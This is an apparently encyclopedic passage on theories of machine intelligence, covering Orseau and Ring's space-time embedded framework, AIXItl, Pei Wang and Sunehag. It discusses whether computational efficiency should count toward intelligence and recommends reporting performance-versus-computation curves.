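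One way to count computation is to let the environment keep running while the agent thinks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered this but saw no neutral way to choose the environment's speed, because a new observation could arrive every nanosecond or every thousand years. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring objected that earlier theories, including those that limited the agent's resources, still treated the agent as computed outside its environment. In their framework the environment computes the agent, so slow thinking lowers the score only if it leads to less reward. The framework needs no separate penalty for computation, but the score depends on the laws of the chosen environment.

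The argument for including efficiency in the definition of intelligence is that blind search would otherwise qualify. AIXItl with large enough limits would rank above any person, even though it might only try every short program. Pei Wang's definition excludes this kind of success because it requires a system to cope with insufficient resources. Sunehag's less strict approach still counts success through enormous effort, but calls it "grind" and reserves a high level of grasp for systems that need less work.

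If a rat reached every human standard with fewer operations than a person needs, its grasp would be better, and on an efficiency-based view it would be more intelligent. Legg and Hutter would call the two equally intelligent and the rat more efficient. The choice between these descriptions matters little for comparing real systems, provided people report the whole curve of performance against computation. Performance at a very large computation budget is close to what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure, and the rest of the curve shows how much of that performance a user with less computation can get.
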